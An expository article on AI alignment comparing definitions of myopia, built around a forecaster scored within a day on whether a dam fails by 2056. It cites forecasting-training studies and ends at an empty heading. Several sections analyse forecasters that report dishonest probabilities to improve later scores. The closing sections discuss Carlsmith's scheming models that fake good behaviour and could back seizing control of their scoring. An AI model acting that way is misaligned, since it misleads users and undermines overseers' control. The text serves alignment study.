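# Is a forecaster of distant events myopic if it is scored at once? The definitions of myopia compared

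## What does it mean to score a forecast of a distant event today?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, call a system myopic when it is short-sighted in a way that might make it safer. They reason that a system whose choices do not depend on distant results has nothing to gain from long plans, including plans that work against the people who run it. A forecaster is a system that outputs a probability for a stated event. Suppose someone asks a forecaster on Monday how likely a certain dam is to fail by 2056, and scores its answer on Tuesday. Writers define myopia in different ways, and their definitions can disagree about whether a forecaster is myopic when it is scored within a day on an event that may be thirty years away.

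That depends partly on what the score measures. On Tuesday nobody knows whether the dam will fail, so whoever computes the score has to compare the forecast with something that already exists, such as the recorded answer to another question or an engineer's opinion. We call this the yardstick.

### The squared-error score

Most work on AI forecasting uses the squared-error score, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. The score is (p − v)², where p is the forecast and v is the value it is scored against, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster that knows nothing.

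Now suppose that, on everything the forecaster has to go on, the yardstick has a 25% chance of reading yes. If the forecaster states p, its expected penalty (the average over both readings, weighted by their chances) is

0.25 × (1 − p)² + 0.75 × p² = (p − 0.25)² + 0.1875.

A square is never negative, so the smallest expected penalty is 0.1875, and only the forecast p = 0.25 attains it. The expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.10 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50. By the same algebra, the expected penalty for any chance q of a yes is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for stating something other than q, and the second comes from the yardstick's unpredictability, which no forecast removes. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the honest probability is the single best report.

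The proof requires q to stay fixed as p varies. If the forecast can influence what it is scored against, the second term also changes with p, and an honest forecast may no longer have the lowest loss.

Even where the proof holds, it applies to averages, so a single score is poor evidence about a single forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with the roll of a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6. If a six does come up, that forecast receives a penalty of 0.69, while a forecast that a six was certain receives none. Over many rolls, however, the average penalty is 0.14 for the forecast of 1/6 and 0.83 for the forecast of certainty.

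A score can also rank forecasts in the same order as a strictly proper score without being strictly proper itself. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) introduced an index that ranks forecasters in exactly the same order as the squared-error score, and at first claimed that the index must therefore be strictly proper too. It withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026. For example, the square root of a single squared-error penalty is the distance between p and v, which puts individual forecasts in the same order as the penalty. But with a 25% chance of yes, the expected distance is 0.25 + 0.5p, which is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster graded on distance does best by reporting 0% instead of 25%.

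### Four times that "long-term" runs together

When people call the dam forecast long-term, they may have any of four times in mind. The forecaster makes the forecast on Monday, and the trainer scores it on Tuesday. The event, if it happens, will happen by 2056. The forecast's own effects begin on Wednesday, when an engineer reads it, and continue for years. The owner orders repairs the next year, and a decade later the forecast may have affected whether a town has grown up in the valley below.

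"Immediately scored" means only that the score comes soon after the forecast. It doesn't specify when the event or the forecast's effects happen. The event can even come before the forecast, because a trainer can ask about a past event as long as the forecaster doesn't know how it turned out. A forecast can also have effects before it is scored, if somebody reads it first.

Myopia could refer to any of these gaps. The dam forecaster is as myopic as a system can be if judged by the interval between forecast and score, but far-sighted if judged by how distant the events it forecasts are.

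### The training signal and the learned objective

The distinction between the training signal and the learned objective is separate from the four times. The training signal is the set of scores or rewards that the trainer uses to adjust a system. The learned objective is what the trained system itself tries to achieve, if anything.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, shows why the two can differ. The model produces a batch of answers to the same question (16 in most of Levy's runs), and a program gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning, which trains by reward rather than by worked example. The reward formula stays in the trainer's code, and the model acquires whatever pattern of computation happened to produce well-rewarded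 answers. That might be a procedure for estimating how often dams fail, or one for guessing what reviewers think about dams, or conceivably an aim of getting low penalties. Wherever these lead to the same numbers, they get the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

Training with a strictly proper score also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will give honest probabilities. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model of 14 billion parameters with the negative squared error as its reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its batch, which shrinks the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Removing that division reduced the share of extreme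 forecasts to 7.9%. Levy found that models trained on outcomes, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, settled on 50% for every question. These results don't prove that the models had acquired goals of their own, but they do show that a reward that favours honest probabilities may not produce a system that gives them. Similarly, a short-sighted reward may not produce a short-sighted system.

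### One dam, five ways of scoring

The forecaster states the probability p that the dam fails by 2056. Its trainer could arrange the scoring in any of five ways.

1. Archived answer. The trainer swaps in an old question of the same form, such as whether some other dam, standing in 1995, would fail by 2025. The answer is on file and the forecaster has not seen it. The score arrives at once.
2. Sealed verdict. Before the forecaster answers, a reviewer drawn by lot from a large pool has considered the dam and recorded yes or no. Of the reviewers in the pool, 25% say yes. The trainer opens the record after the forecast and computes the penalty.
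3. Open verdict. The reviewer reads the forecast first and then writes yes or no. The score still comes the same day, but the forecast can now sway its own yardstick.
4. Linked questions. Each verdict is sealed, but the trainer publishes each forecast, and publication changes how hard tomorrow's question is. Reviewers who all agree make an easy question, since the part of the penalty that no forecast can remove is then 0. An even split makes the hardest, with 0.25. Today's forecast cannot touch today's yardstick, but it can change what score is within reach tomorrow.
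5. Waiting for the event. The trainer files the forecast and computes the penalty in 2056, or when the dam fails.

Whether the verdict is sealed or open, the forecaster is scored only on a present verdict about the event, not on the event itself. Suppose the best reading of the engineering data puts the chance of failure at 10%, while a quarter of the reviewers say yes. With the verdict sealed, a forecast of 0.25 has the lowest expected penalty, 0.1875 by the calculation above, and the engineer's forecast of 0.10 has an expected penalty of 0.21. If the dam bursts in 2040, the score does not change. The dam affects the penalty only through what reviewers think of it today, so the forecaster's incentive is the same however well their verdicts predict dam failures.

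An archived answer provides an established fact to score against, but the fact is about another dam. Scoring the forecast against what happens to the dam in question requires waiting thirty years, so the forecaster is not scored immediately.

### How present-day forecasters get their scores

The case is more realistic than the dam example suggests. Language models now make many forecasts of elections, wars and prices, and according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the best systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its index in early 2026, superforecasters led its leaderboard with a squared-error score of 0.086, and the best AI entries stood at 0.103. Developers need scores to train such systems, and scores based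 on real events arrive slowly.

Researchers usually avoid the wait by asking a language model about events that happened after its training text was collected but whose outcomes are already known. Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and picked a moment for each between its opening and its scheduled close. They gave the model headlines from before that moment and asked for a probability p. Because they already knew the outcome v, they could compute the reward −(p − v)² immediately. They showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would have been learning the answers. After further training on 100,000 machine-written questions, the combined forecasts of seven runs scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices (lower is better).

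In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a larger archive because, they write, waiting for events is "too slow as a feedback loop for training". One language model turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date, and another filtered and rewrote them. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer and had to be repaired or removed, which left about 52,000. A model trained on the unrepaired questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

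These archives don't go back far. Chandak and colleagues kept questions that resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, since the model's training text might already contain the answers to much older ones. An archived question that spans thirty years would need a model trained on no text from the past thirty years, so this arrangement is more of a thought experiment for the dam than for next month's election.

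Some training methods also wait for the event before scoring a forecast, but only over short spans. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which a model searches for evidence on questions that are still open. The reward is the negative squared error between the forecast and the real outcome, and training updates the model day by day as outcomes come in. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes live rewards of this kind as "sparse and delayed". For a question with a deadline in 2056, the reward would arrive after the model had gone out of use.

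When an event is too far off to wait for, some trainers and examiners score the forecast against a present opinion. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most money traded and based the reward on the current market price, not on outcomes. The main reward was cross-entropy, a different strictly proper score, but the logic is the same. The price was fixed when Levy collected the questions, so it resembles the sealed verdict, except that it is a probability instead of a yes or no. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

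Levy preferred prices because outcomes are noisy, as in the die example. To measure this noise, Levy trained a small model on school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the true number. In another, it compared the answer with either 0 or 100, drawn at random with the true number as the percentage chance of drawing 100, much as an event either happens or does not. The model reached about 75% correct in the first version and about 65% in the second, which was no better than when it was rewarded only for correct formatting. In an October 2026 note, Levy cautioned that all the outcome-based experiments kept the division by spread that Turtel and colleagues had removed, which weakens them as evidence against training on outcomes.

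*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that draws many of its questions from betting and forecasting sites, scores forecasts of distant events in much the same way. Every night until such a question resolves, the benchmark computes the squared distance between the forecast and the site's crowd forecast from the day before. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, notes resolution dates as late as 31 December 2050 in the set of these questions it used. A forecast on such a question gets a provisional score within a day and may continue to have one for decades. The crowd forecast changes after the scored forecast is submitted, and members of the crowd can read the scored forecast if it is public.

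*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) is an older precedent from human forecasting. It describes a method in which two separate panels of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other panel's median. The paper proposes this for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and it acknowledges two problems with the incentives. In a simplified version with three forecasters who win only if they all agree, everyone can win by writing zero. Forecasters with private evidence also have reason to leave it out if the other panel is unlikely to know it. The paper's remedies are to recruit people with strong records and to make the panels large. Both problems arise because the score measures agreement with other forecasters' present judgements and does not depend on the actual death toll.

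Consistency checks score forecasts without any outside standard. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask a forecaster several logically related questions and measure how badly the answers contradict each other. If a forecaster gives 25% to the dam failing by 2056 and 85% to its not failing, the two add up to 110%. Someone who could bet against both numbers would profit whatever happened to the dam, and the researchers use the size of that guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Their formula gives about 0.016 here, and they count anything above 0.01 as a failed check. The score is available at once for any deadline, and the team released 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

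Among the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better squared-error scores. For one of their two overall measures of consistency, the correlation was 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 on questions made from news stories. They attribute part of this to stronger models being better at both. But a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks, and adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve accuracy. Consistency is therefore safer to use for comparing existing forecasters than as a target for training them.

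Logical consistency has still become a training target, alongside accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise the forecasts of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They took questions with known outcomes and had another model write related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, or a chain of ever broader claims. The training loss has three parts of roughly equal weight: the squared error on the original questions, a penalty for logical inconsistency, and a penalty for straying far from the first forecasts. Both penalties also apply to the related questions. On new questions, the revised forecasts had 9.3% lower squared error than the originals, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%. The researchers did not collect outcomes for the related questions, even where they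 could have deduced them, so the training signal on those questions came entirely from other forecasts.

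## Is it myopic if only the current answer's score counts?

One family of definitions classifies a system according to which scores it considers when making decisions. Under these definitions, a forecaster that answers one question and receives one penalty each day is myopic if it considers only that day's penalty when choosing its answer.

### Weights on later scores

In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a notation that covers many kinds of short-sightedness. A system's decisions and rewards are each numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and w(n, i) is how much weight the system gives reward i when it makes decision n. A forecaster's reward is its penalty with the sign reversed.

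Demski called the strictest case absolute myopia:

w(n, i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise.

Only Monday's reward then counts toward Monday's decision. The usual contrast is exponential discounting, where w(n, i) = γ^(i − n) for the current reward and all later ones, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, Tuesday's reward has 0.9 times the weight of Monday's in Monday's decision, and Wednesday's has 0.81 times. With γ = 0, only Monday's reward counts, which is absolute myopia again.

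Demski also suggested a much broader test, under which an objective is myopic if its weights cannot be written as a function of i alone. If they can, the system ranks future rewards the same way in every decision, so it is dynamically consistent. Exponential discounting with any γ above 0 is consistent, because γ^(i − n) is γ^i divided by γ^n, and dividing all of one decision's weights by the same number changes none of its choices. Absolute myopia is inconsistent, because only Monday's reward counts in Monday's decision and only Tuesday's counts in Tuesday's, so no single list of weights fits both.

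The broader test gives some odd results. Under hyperbolic discounting, w(n, i) = 1/(i − n + 1), so the current reward has weight 1, the next 1/2 and the one after 1/3. If such a system can choose a reward of 0.04 on day 10 or 0.07 on day 11, then on day 1 it values these at 0.0040 and 0.0064, and prefers to wait. On day 10 it values them at 0.040 and 0.035, and takes the smaller one. Its decisions conflict, so it counts as myopic, although it gives some weight to rewards years away. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.01 doesn't count as myopic, although it gives the next reward only 1% of the current one's weight. The test therefore measures whether a system's decisions at different times conflict, not how short-sighted the system is. Demski later wrote that any definition, including this one, was probably too hasty.

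Two later accounts give absolute myopia other names. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a "time discount rate of zero". They must mean a discount factor of zero, since their agent never does badly now to do better later. To an economist, a discount rate of zero would mean that the future counts in full. Their example is a system that imitates a person. It would not give the person an overly simple plan just to make it easier to imitate the person carrying it out.

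*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) uses the term "value myopia" for agents that place no value on future states or rewards. In the post's interpretation, a predictive model is myopic in this sense if it values only the accuracy of its next prediction.

All three are versions of per-step myopia, in which only a decision's own score counts, but they aren't equivalent. A forecaster that ignored every future score but wanted the dam to be standing in 2056 would not be value-myopic, because it would value a future state of the world. Demski's weights apply only to rewards, so they don't cover such a wish. Xu and Hubinger apply their definition to the learned objective, and add that myopic training is not enough to guarantee a myopic objective.

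### Trading today's score for tomorrow's

Per-step myopia rules out accepting a higher expected penalty on one question to make a later one easier, as could happen with the linked questions. On Monday, a quarter of the reviewers say the dam will fail by 2056, so a forecast of 0.25 has the lowest expected penalty. Tuesday's question is about a second dam. If the trainer publishes a forecast of 0.25 on Monday, nobody reacts, and on Tuesday 35% of reviewers expect the second dam to fail. If the trainer publishes 0.45, the second dam's owner is alarmed and releases a reassuring inspection report overnight, and on Tuesday only 15% expect a failure. Tuesday's question is then easier because the reviewers agree more.

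| Monday's forecast | Monday's expected penalty | Tuesday's lowest expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 | 0.4150 |
| 0.45 | 0.2275 | 0.1275 | 0.3550 |

Reporting 0.45 worsens Monday's score by 0.04 and improves Tuesday's by 0.10. A per-step myopic forecaster gives Tuesday's improvement no weight and reports 0.25. For a forecaster with discount factor γ, the net gain from exaggerating is 0.10γ − 0.04, which is positive when γ is greater than 0.4. If the easier question came ten days later, γ^10 would have to exceed 0.4, which requires γ above about 0.91.

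The hyperbolic discounter values Tuesday's saving at half, or 0.05, so it exaggerates. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.3 reports 0.25. Demski's broader test classifies the hyperbolic discounter as myopic and the exponential one as not, so a trainer can't use it to predict which forecaster will distort today's number to improve tomorrow's score. A forecaster that is myopic under the narrow definition won't do so.

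Per-step myopia worsens a forecaster's total score. If the same opportunity came up every day, a forecaster that always took it would lose 0.04 and gain 0.10 on each day after the first. Demski tried defining myopia by such missed opportunities, as a failure to make changes that would raise some rewards and lower none, but found this unsatisfying because it describes a system only by what it fails to do. In an earlier post, *Partial Agency*, Demski called it a "weird thing" to train a game-playing agent to do well in a single round at the expense of its long-run reward. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, an agent can win by going straight more often than is best for any one round. Giving up long-run reward makes more sense for a forecaster, because it would have to publish numbers it doesn't believe to get that reward.

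The weights in these calculations connect decisions to rewards, so they would be the same for a question about the dam in 2056 as for one about next week's football. A forecaster with an archived answer, a sealed verdict or an open verdict is therefore per-step myopic as long as it pursues only each answer's own score.

But immediate scoring alone doesn't make a forecaster per-step myopic. A linked-questions forecaster with γ = 0.9 also gets its score within a day, and it exaggerates. A trainer can't tell which kind of forecaster they have by testing it on archived questions, because no forecast there affects any later question. A forecaster with γ = 0.9 then can't raise its later scores by giving up some of its current one, so it gives the same answers as a forecaster with γ = 0.

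### Decision order and calendar time

Suppose instead that the trainer waits for the event before scoring the forecast. If we index each reward by the decision that earned it, this forecaster is still per-step myopic, because the penalty belongs to today's forecast however late it arrives, and so gets a weight of 1. If we index rewards by the date they arrive, the forecaster isn't myopic, because it is working for a reward up to thirty years away. A forecaster that gave no weight to anything after today would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0.10 to one of 0.90.

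The choice affects more than the label. Between now and 2056 the forecaster may make many other decisions, and some of them could affect the dam. If each decision values only the reward it earns itself, the forecaster has no reason to use the later ones to make its old forecast come true. If each decision values every reward still to come, the forecaster does have a reason, even with a steep discount. (Either way, the original forecast might help to bring about its own result, which is a separate problem.)

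Calendar discounting can also distort the forecast itself, because a failure brings the penalty forward. Say the forecaster puts the chance of failure at 10%, and expects that the dam, if it fails, will fail ten years from now. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a penalty in ten years has a weight of about 0.60 and a penalty in thirty years about 0.21. The forecaster then minimises

0.10 × 0.60 × (1 − p)² + 0.90 × 0.21 × p²,

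and the minimum is at about p = 0.24. It more than doubles its honest forecast, because the penalty for missing a failure would come sooner and so count for more. The trainer can prevent this by computing the penalty in 2056 whatever happens to the dam.

The published definitions don't make clear which of the two ways of counting to use. Demski's notation numbers decisions and rewards but doesn't give their times, which favours counting by decision. Yet Demski also describes absolute myopia as choosing each output to maximise the very next reward. If the forecaster answers thousands of other questions before 2056, its next reward will be for one of those, so it isn't myopic by that description.

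Xu and Hubinger's terms "time-limited" and "time discount" suggest that myopia is about calendar time, as does their description of deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later". But their main example is a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, and it works the same however many days an episode lasts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* supports both readings. An agent that places no value on future rewards can't be trying to reduce a penalty in 2056, but a model that cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction can be, if that prediction is about the dam.

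Measuring myopia by calendar time seems closer to the reason people wanted myopic systems. A forecaster that isn't scored until 2056 has a stake in what happens to the dam for thirty years, even if that stake comes from a single decision. The dispute makes no difference for the immediately scored forecaster, because its next score also comes promptly.

### What counts as a step for a language model?

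So far, a step has meant answering one question. But a language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model that reasons before answering may write thousands of them before it states a single probability.

If each token is a step, a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning is not per-step myopic. The penalty depends only on the finished forecast, and GRPO in its usual form credits every token of the answer with the result, so the first line of reasoning is credited for a number that comes thousands of tokens later. A model that was myopic token by token would have no reason to work anything out, because the reasoning is not scored on its own.

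Before developers train a model to forecast, they train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this first stage does not make the model myopic token by token, even though each token has its own score. The paper attributes this to how a transformer, the design behind most language models, works. At each token, a transformer computes lists of numbers called hidden states, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at later tokens read them. When the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, training adjusts everything that contributed to the error, including the computation at the tenth token. The computation at the tenth token therefore comes to serve later predictions as well as the next one.

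One reader of the post offered a toy model that shows the limits of this effect. A shared component processes some text and passes a summary to two predictors, one for the next word and one for the word after that. Training adjusts the summary to suit both, so if space is short, the summary may leave out something the first predictor could have used. But training adjusts the first predictor only for its own word. Predicting a word that would make the following one easier to guess doesn't improve the score, because the second predictor works from the true text, not from the first predictor's guess. Next-token training can therefore divert capacity from one prediction to another, but it doesn't reward a false prediction that makes a later one easier, as the linked questions do.

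### Measuring the diverted effort

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, turned this into a definition and an experiment. Let ℓ_j be the model's expected loss, or penalty, at position j in the text, and let θ_i be the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that it uses at position i. Training follows the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the total loss. That gradient is a sum of terms of the form

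∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j, with j ≥ i,

each of which is the effect of the computation at position i on the loss at position j. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i, called off-diagonal because of where they would sit in a square table of i against j, improve later ones.

If every position had its own parameters, the model would be myopic when each θ_i minimised ℓ_i, taking the parameters at earlier positions as given. Real transformers use the same parameters everywhere. For them, Wu and colleagues define parameters θ̃ as myopic if θ = θ̃ minimises

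Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ),

where θ̃ stays fixed for all the earlier positions and only the current position's θ varies. In other words, given its own past computation, the model can't improve its current predictions by changing how it makes them. Demski had remarked that a myopic system doesn't maximise any one quantity, so that describing it takes something like an equilibrium in game theory, where each player does the best it can given what the others do. This definition has that form, with positions in the text as the players.

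The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching, which is computing something now only because it will be useful later. If the gap is small, a model can make later predictions well enough using "breadcrumbs", information that it computed for the current prediction and that happens to be useful again.

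To train a myopic model, the team let later positions read earlier hidden states as usual but blocked the off-diagonal terms, so that training could not adjust an earlier computation to reduce a later error. They proved that this leads to myopic parameters under certain conditions. One condition is strong convexity, which requires the loss to be bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The loss of a real neural network does not have this shape, so the proof can guide expectations about language models but does not guarantee the result for them.

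They first tried the method on an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position the model receives a random number x and a marker. Usually the right answer is x, but with probability p the marker indicates that the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The efficient approach is to compute sin(10x) at every position, although this doesn't help with the current answer, and add up the stored values when the marker indicates a sum. Without stored values, the model has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

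At p = 0.1, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.016, while myopic training reached only 0.97. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26, the same as the myopic model's loss at p = 1. The ordinarily trained model learned to compute the sines in advance even at p = 0.01, when any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being used.

In natural language the effect was much weaker. The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million short passages. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, an estimated gap of 0.12. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still made good use of breadcrumbs. The researchers also trained a second model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions and was optimized only to predict the next token. Its loss was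 3.26, so helping later predictions raised the ordinary model's loss on current ones by only about 0.02.

In tests on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. These models had already been through ordinary training when the myopic training began, so the comparison doesn't show how a large model would turn out if its training were myopic from the start. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments that trained models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters myopically from scratch. Myopia reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

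In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger gap between myopic and ordinary training in very small models trained on simple children's stories. Myopic training ended with a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary training. The myopic models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the others, so the extra loss must come from something more complex than simple syntax. On an artificial task where one layer had to prepare information for the next, the myopic models failed to learn the solution at all.

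Rofin and colleagues also identified what they call circuit sharing, a way for a model to compute things it doesn't yet need even without off-diagonal terms. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns where it is useful will also run where it isn't. A position can therefore still hold information its own prediction doesn't require when the off-diagonal terms are blocked. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, they found that the internal features that most influenced later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to a simple readout of upcoming tokens. They take this as strong evidence that information about upcoming tokens comes mostly from breadcrumbs.

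How much a model looks ahead also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on next-token prediction carried information about much later tokens on a path-finding task, but mainly about the next few on another task. *LightMTP* (2026) tests methods that explicitly train a model to anticipate several tokens, and finds that at the scale it studied, more anticipation eventually makes next-token prediction worse. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes to ease this conflict by giving the model a separate place to make its next-token prediction, so that the rest of its computation is freer to prepare for later tokens.

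These experiments give no reason to doubt that the dam forecaster is per-step myopic when a step is one answered question. They measure how earlier tokens help later ones in the same text, and a forecaster can use its first thousand tokens to prepare for the last without giving Tuesday's question any weight on Monday. But if the trainer puts Monday's and Tuesday's questions in one continuous text, Tuesday's answer can draw on hidden states from Monday's. Tuesday's score will then adjust the computation behind Monday's answer, even though each answer has its own score. To prevent this, the trainer can start a new text for each question or block the off-diagonal terms between questions.

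## Is it myopic if scores from later episodes do not count?

Per-episode myopia is a looser standard than per-step myopia. The trainer groups decisions into episodes and adds up the scores within each one. A decision may then take account of every score in its own episode and none outside it. In Demski's notation,

w(n, i) = 1 if decision n and reward i belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise.

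A chess program can be per-episode myopic if each game is an episode. It will give up its queen on move 20 to win on move 40, but it won't lose today's game to make tomorrow's opponent careless.

Per-episode myopia is the same as per-step myopia if every episode contains a single step. If one episode covers everything the system ever does, all the weights are 1 and the definition rules nothing out. So we learn little from being told whether the dam forecaster is per-episode myopic unless we know where its episodes end.

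### Episodes, memory and looking ahead

"Episodic" and "myopic" do not mean the same thing. Demski treated them as the same in *Partial Agency* and corrected the mistake in *Defining Myopia* (2019), after Rohin Shah had summarised the earlier post in terms of the "iid" (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Under this assumption, each training example is drawn afresh from the same source, whatever the system did with earlier ones. If it holds between episodes, nothing the system does in one episode can raise its score in another. Training then gives no reward for strategies that span episodes, even if the learning algorithm is able to find them.

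The archived questions fit this description, but the linked questions don't, because today's forecast affects tomorrow's question even if a trainer calls each question an episode.

Demski's correction was that a system can be myopic without any such separation. When a system predicts a sequence item by item, we may want it to get each next item right rather than maximize its accuracy over the whole sequence, since maximizing overall accuracy could give it a reason to manipulate later items. A forecaster that reports an honest 0.25 on linked questions is myopic in this way, even though it could score higher with a strategy that spans questions.

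Demski also distinguished looking ahead from remembering, which are easy to confuse because both stop at the end of the episode in an episodic setting. A forecaster could reread five years of its own forecasts and scores before answering and still be myopic, if it gives no weight to tomorrow's penalty. A forecaster that keeps no records might exaggerate on Monday to make Tuesday's question easier. Demski considered such systems more exotic, but they are possible, because the exaggeration works whether or not the forecaster remembers it on Tuesday. Wiping a forecaster's memory between questions therefore doesn't make it myopic.

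### Three boundaries for one forecaster

Suppose the trainer scores every forecast within a day and changes only the length of the episode.

With one question per episode, the forecaster is per-step myopic and reports 0.25.

A per-episode forecaster exaggerates when a month-long episode contains thirty linked questions. In the earlier example, reporting 0.45 raised today's penalty by 0.04 and lowered tomorrow's by 0.10. If the same opportunity comes up daily, the forecaster exaggerates on the first 29 days and lowers its total penalty for the month by 29 × 0.06 = 1.74. On the last day it reports its honest probability, because the next question belongs to another episode. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would exaggerate on that day too. The per-episode forecaster therefore meets the per-episode definition of myopia even though it reports dishonestly on 29 of the 30 days.

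Now suppose the episode lasts until 2056. Each year the forecaster gives a new probability that the dam will fail by then, and the trainer scores it the same day against a reviewer's sealed verdict. In the first year 25% of reviewers say the dam will fail, so the lowest expected penalty is 0.1875. If the forecaster instead says failure is certain, its expected penalty is 0.75, which is 0.5625 higher. But the trainer publishes the forecast, the alarmed owner rebuilds the spillway, and from then on only 5% of reviewers say the dam will fail. The lowest expected penalty falls to 0.0475, which is 0.14 lower each year, or 4.06 lower over the remaining 29 forecasts.

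That happens to be good for the town below the dam, but the scores reward agreement among reviewers, not safety. If the dam decayed until 95% of reviewers expected it to fail, the lowest expected penalty would also be 0.0475. A forecaster with this episode has a stake in the dam for thirty years and could gain from either repair or neglect, even though its trainer scores each forecast within a day.

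### The episode that training rewards

A trainer can't settle the matter by writing "one question = one episode" in the design, because "episode" has two meanings. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes them in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit seems natural to the designer, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode may be much shorter than those six months, but it can't be longer, because no adjustment to the model could have responded to anything that happened after 1 July.

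By this standard, a trainer who wants a thirty-year episode has to keep training for thirty years. If the trainer writes "the episode ends in 2056" but stops training after six months, the incentivized episode is at most six months long, even though the intuitive episode is thirty years long.

The incentivized episode can also be longer than the one the designer intended. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode, but some training procedures push the agent to give, which makes the incentivized episode longer than a day. The linked questions have the same structure. Carlsmith therefore advises designers to examine the training process and run experiments before they assume that the two episodes are the same.

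A supervisor who is good at predicting the future complicates the definition. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a supervisor predicts how many gold coins a model's action will eventually bring and immediately rewards the model based on that prediction. If the predictions were perfect, training would adjust the model exactly as if the reward had been given after the coins arrived. Carlsmith still ends the incentivized episode at the reward, because the coins had no causal influence on the reward.

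If the dam forecaster's reviewer reads the forecast before settling on a verdict, the reviewer could foresee that it will lead to repairs and score it accordingly. Tuesday's score would then reflect the forecast's expected effects over thirty years, although by Carlsmith's definition the episode ended on Tuesday. This can't happen if the verdict is sealed before the reviewer sees the forecast, however well the reviewer predicts the dam's fate.

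Some trainers may want the open arrangement. Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to raise profits over the next year but can't wait a year for each reward. The company could instead reward actions that look likely to raise profits. The model might then learn only to impress the assessor, or it might come to care about profits, in which case its goal would extend beyond the episode that trained it.

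Confining a model's goal to the episode gives little reassurance if the episode is long. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* points out that a model that wants only reward within the current episode can still fake good behaviour to get it, especially in a long episode. If episodes lasted a month, such a model would have a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the scoring process, provided the attempt paid off within the month. Carlsmith also suspects that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, since the model gets more practice reasoning about distant results, but describes part of this intuition as very hazy.

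### One task trained both ways

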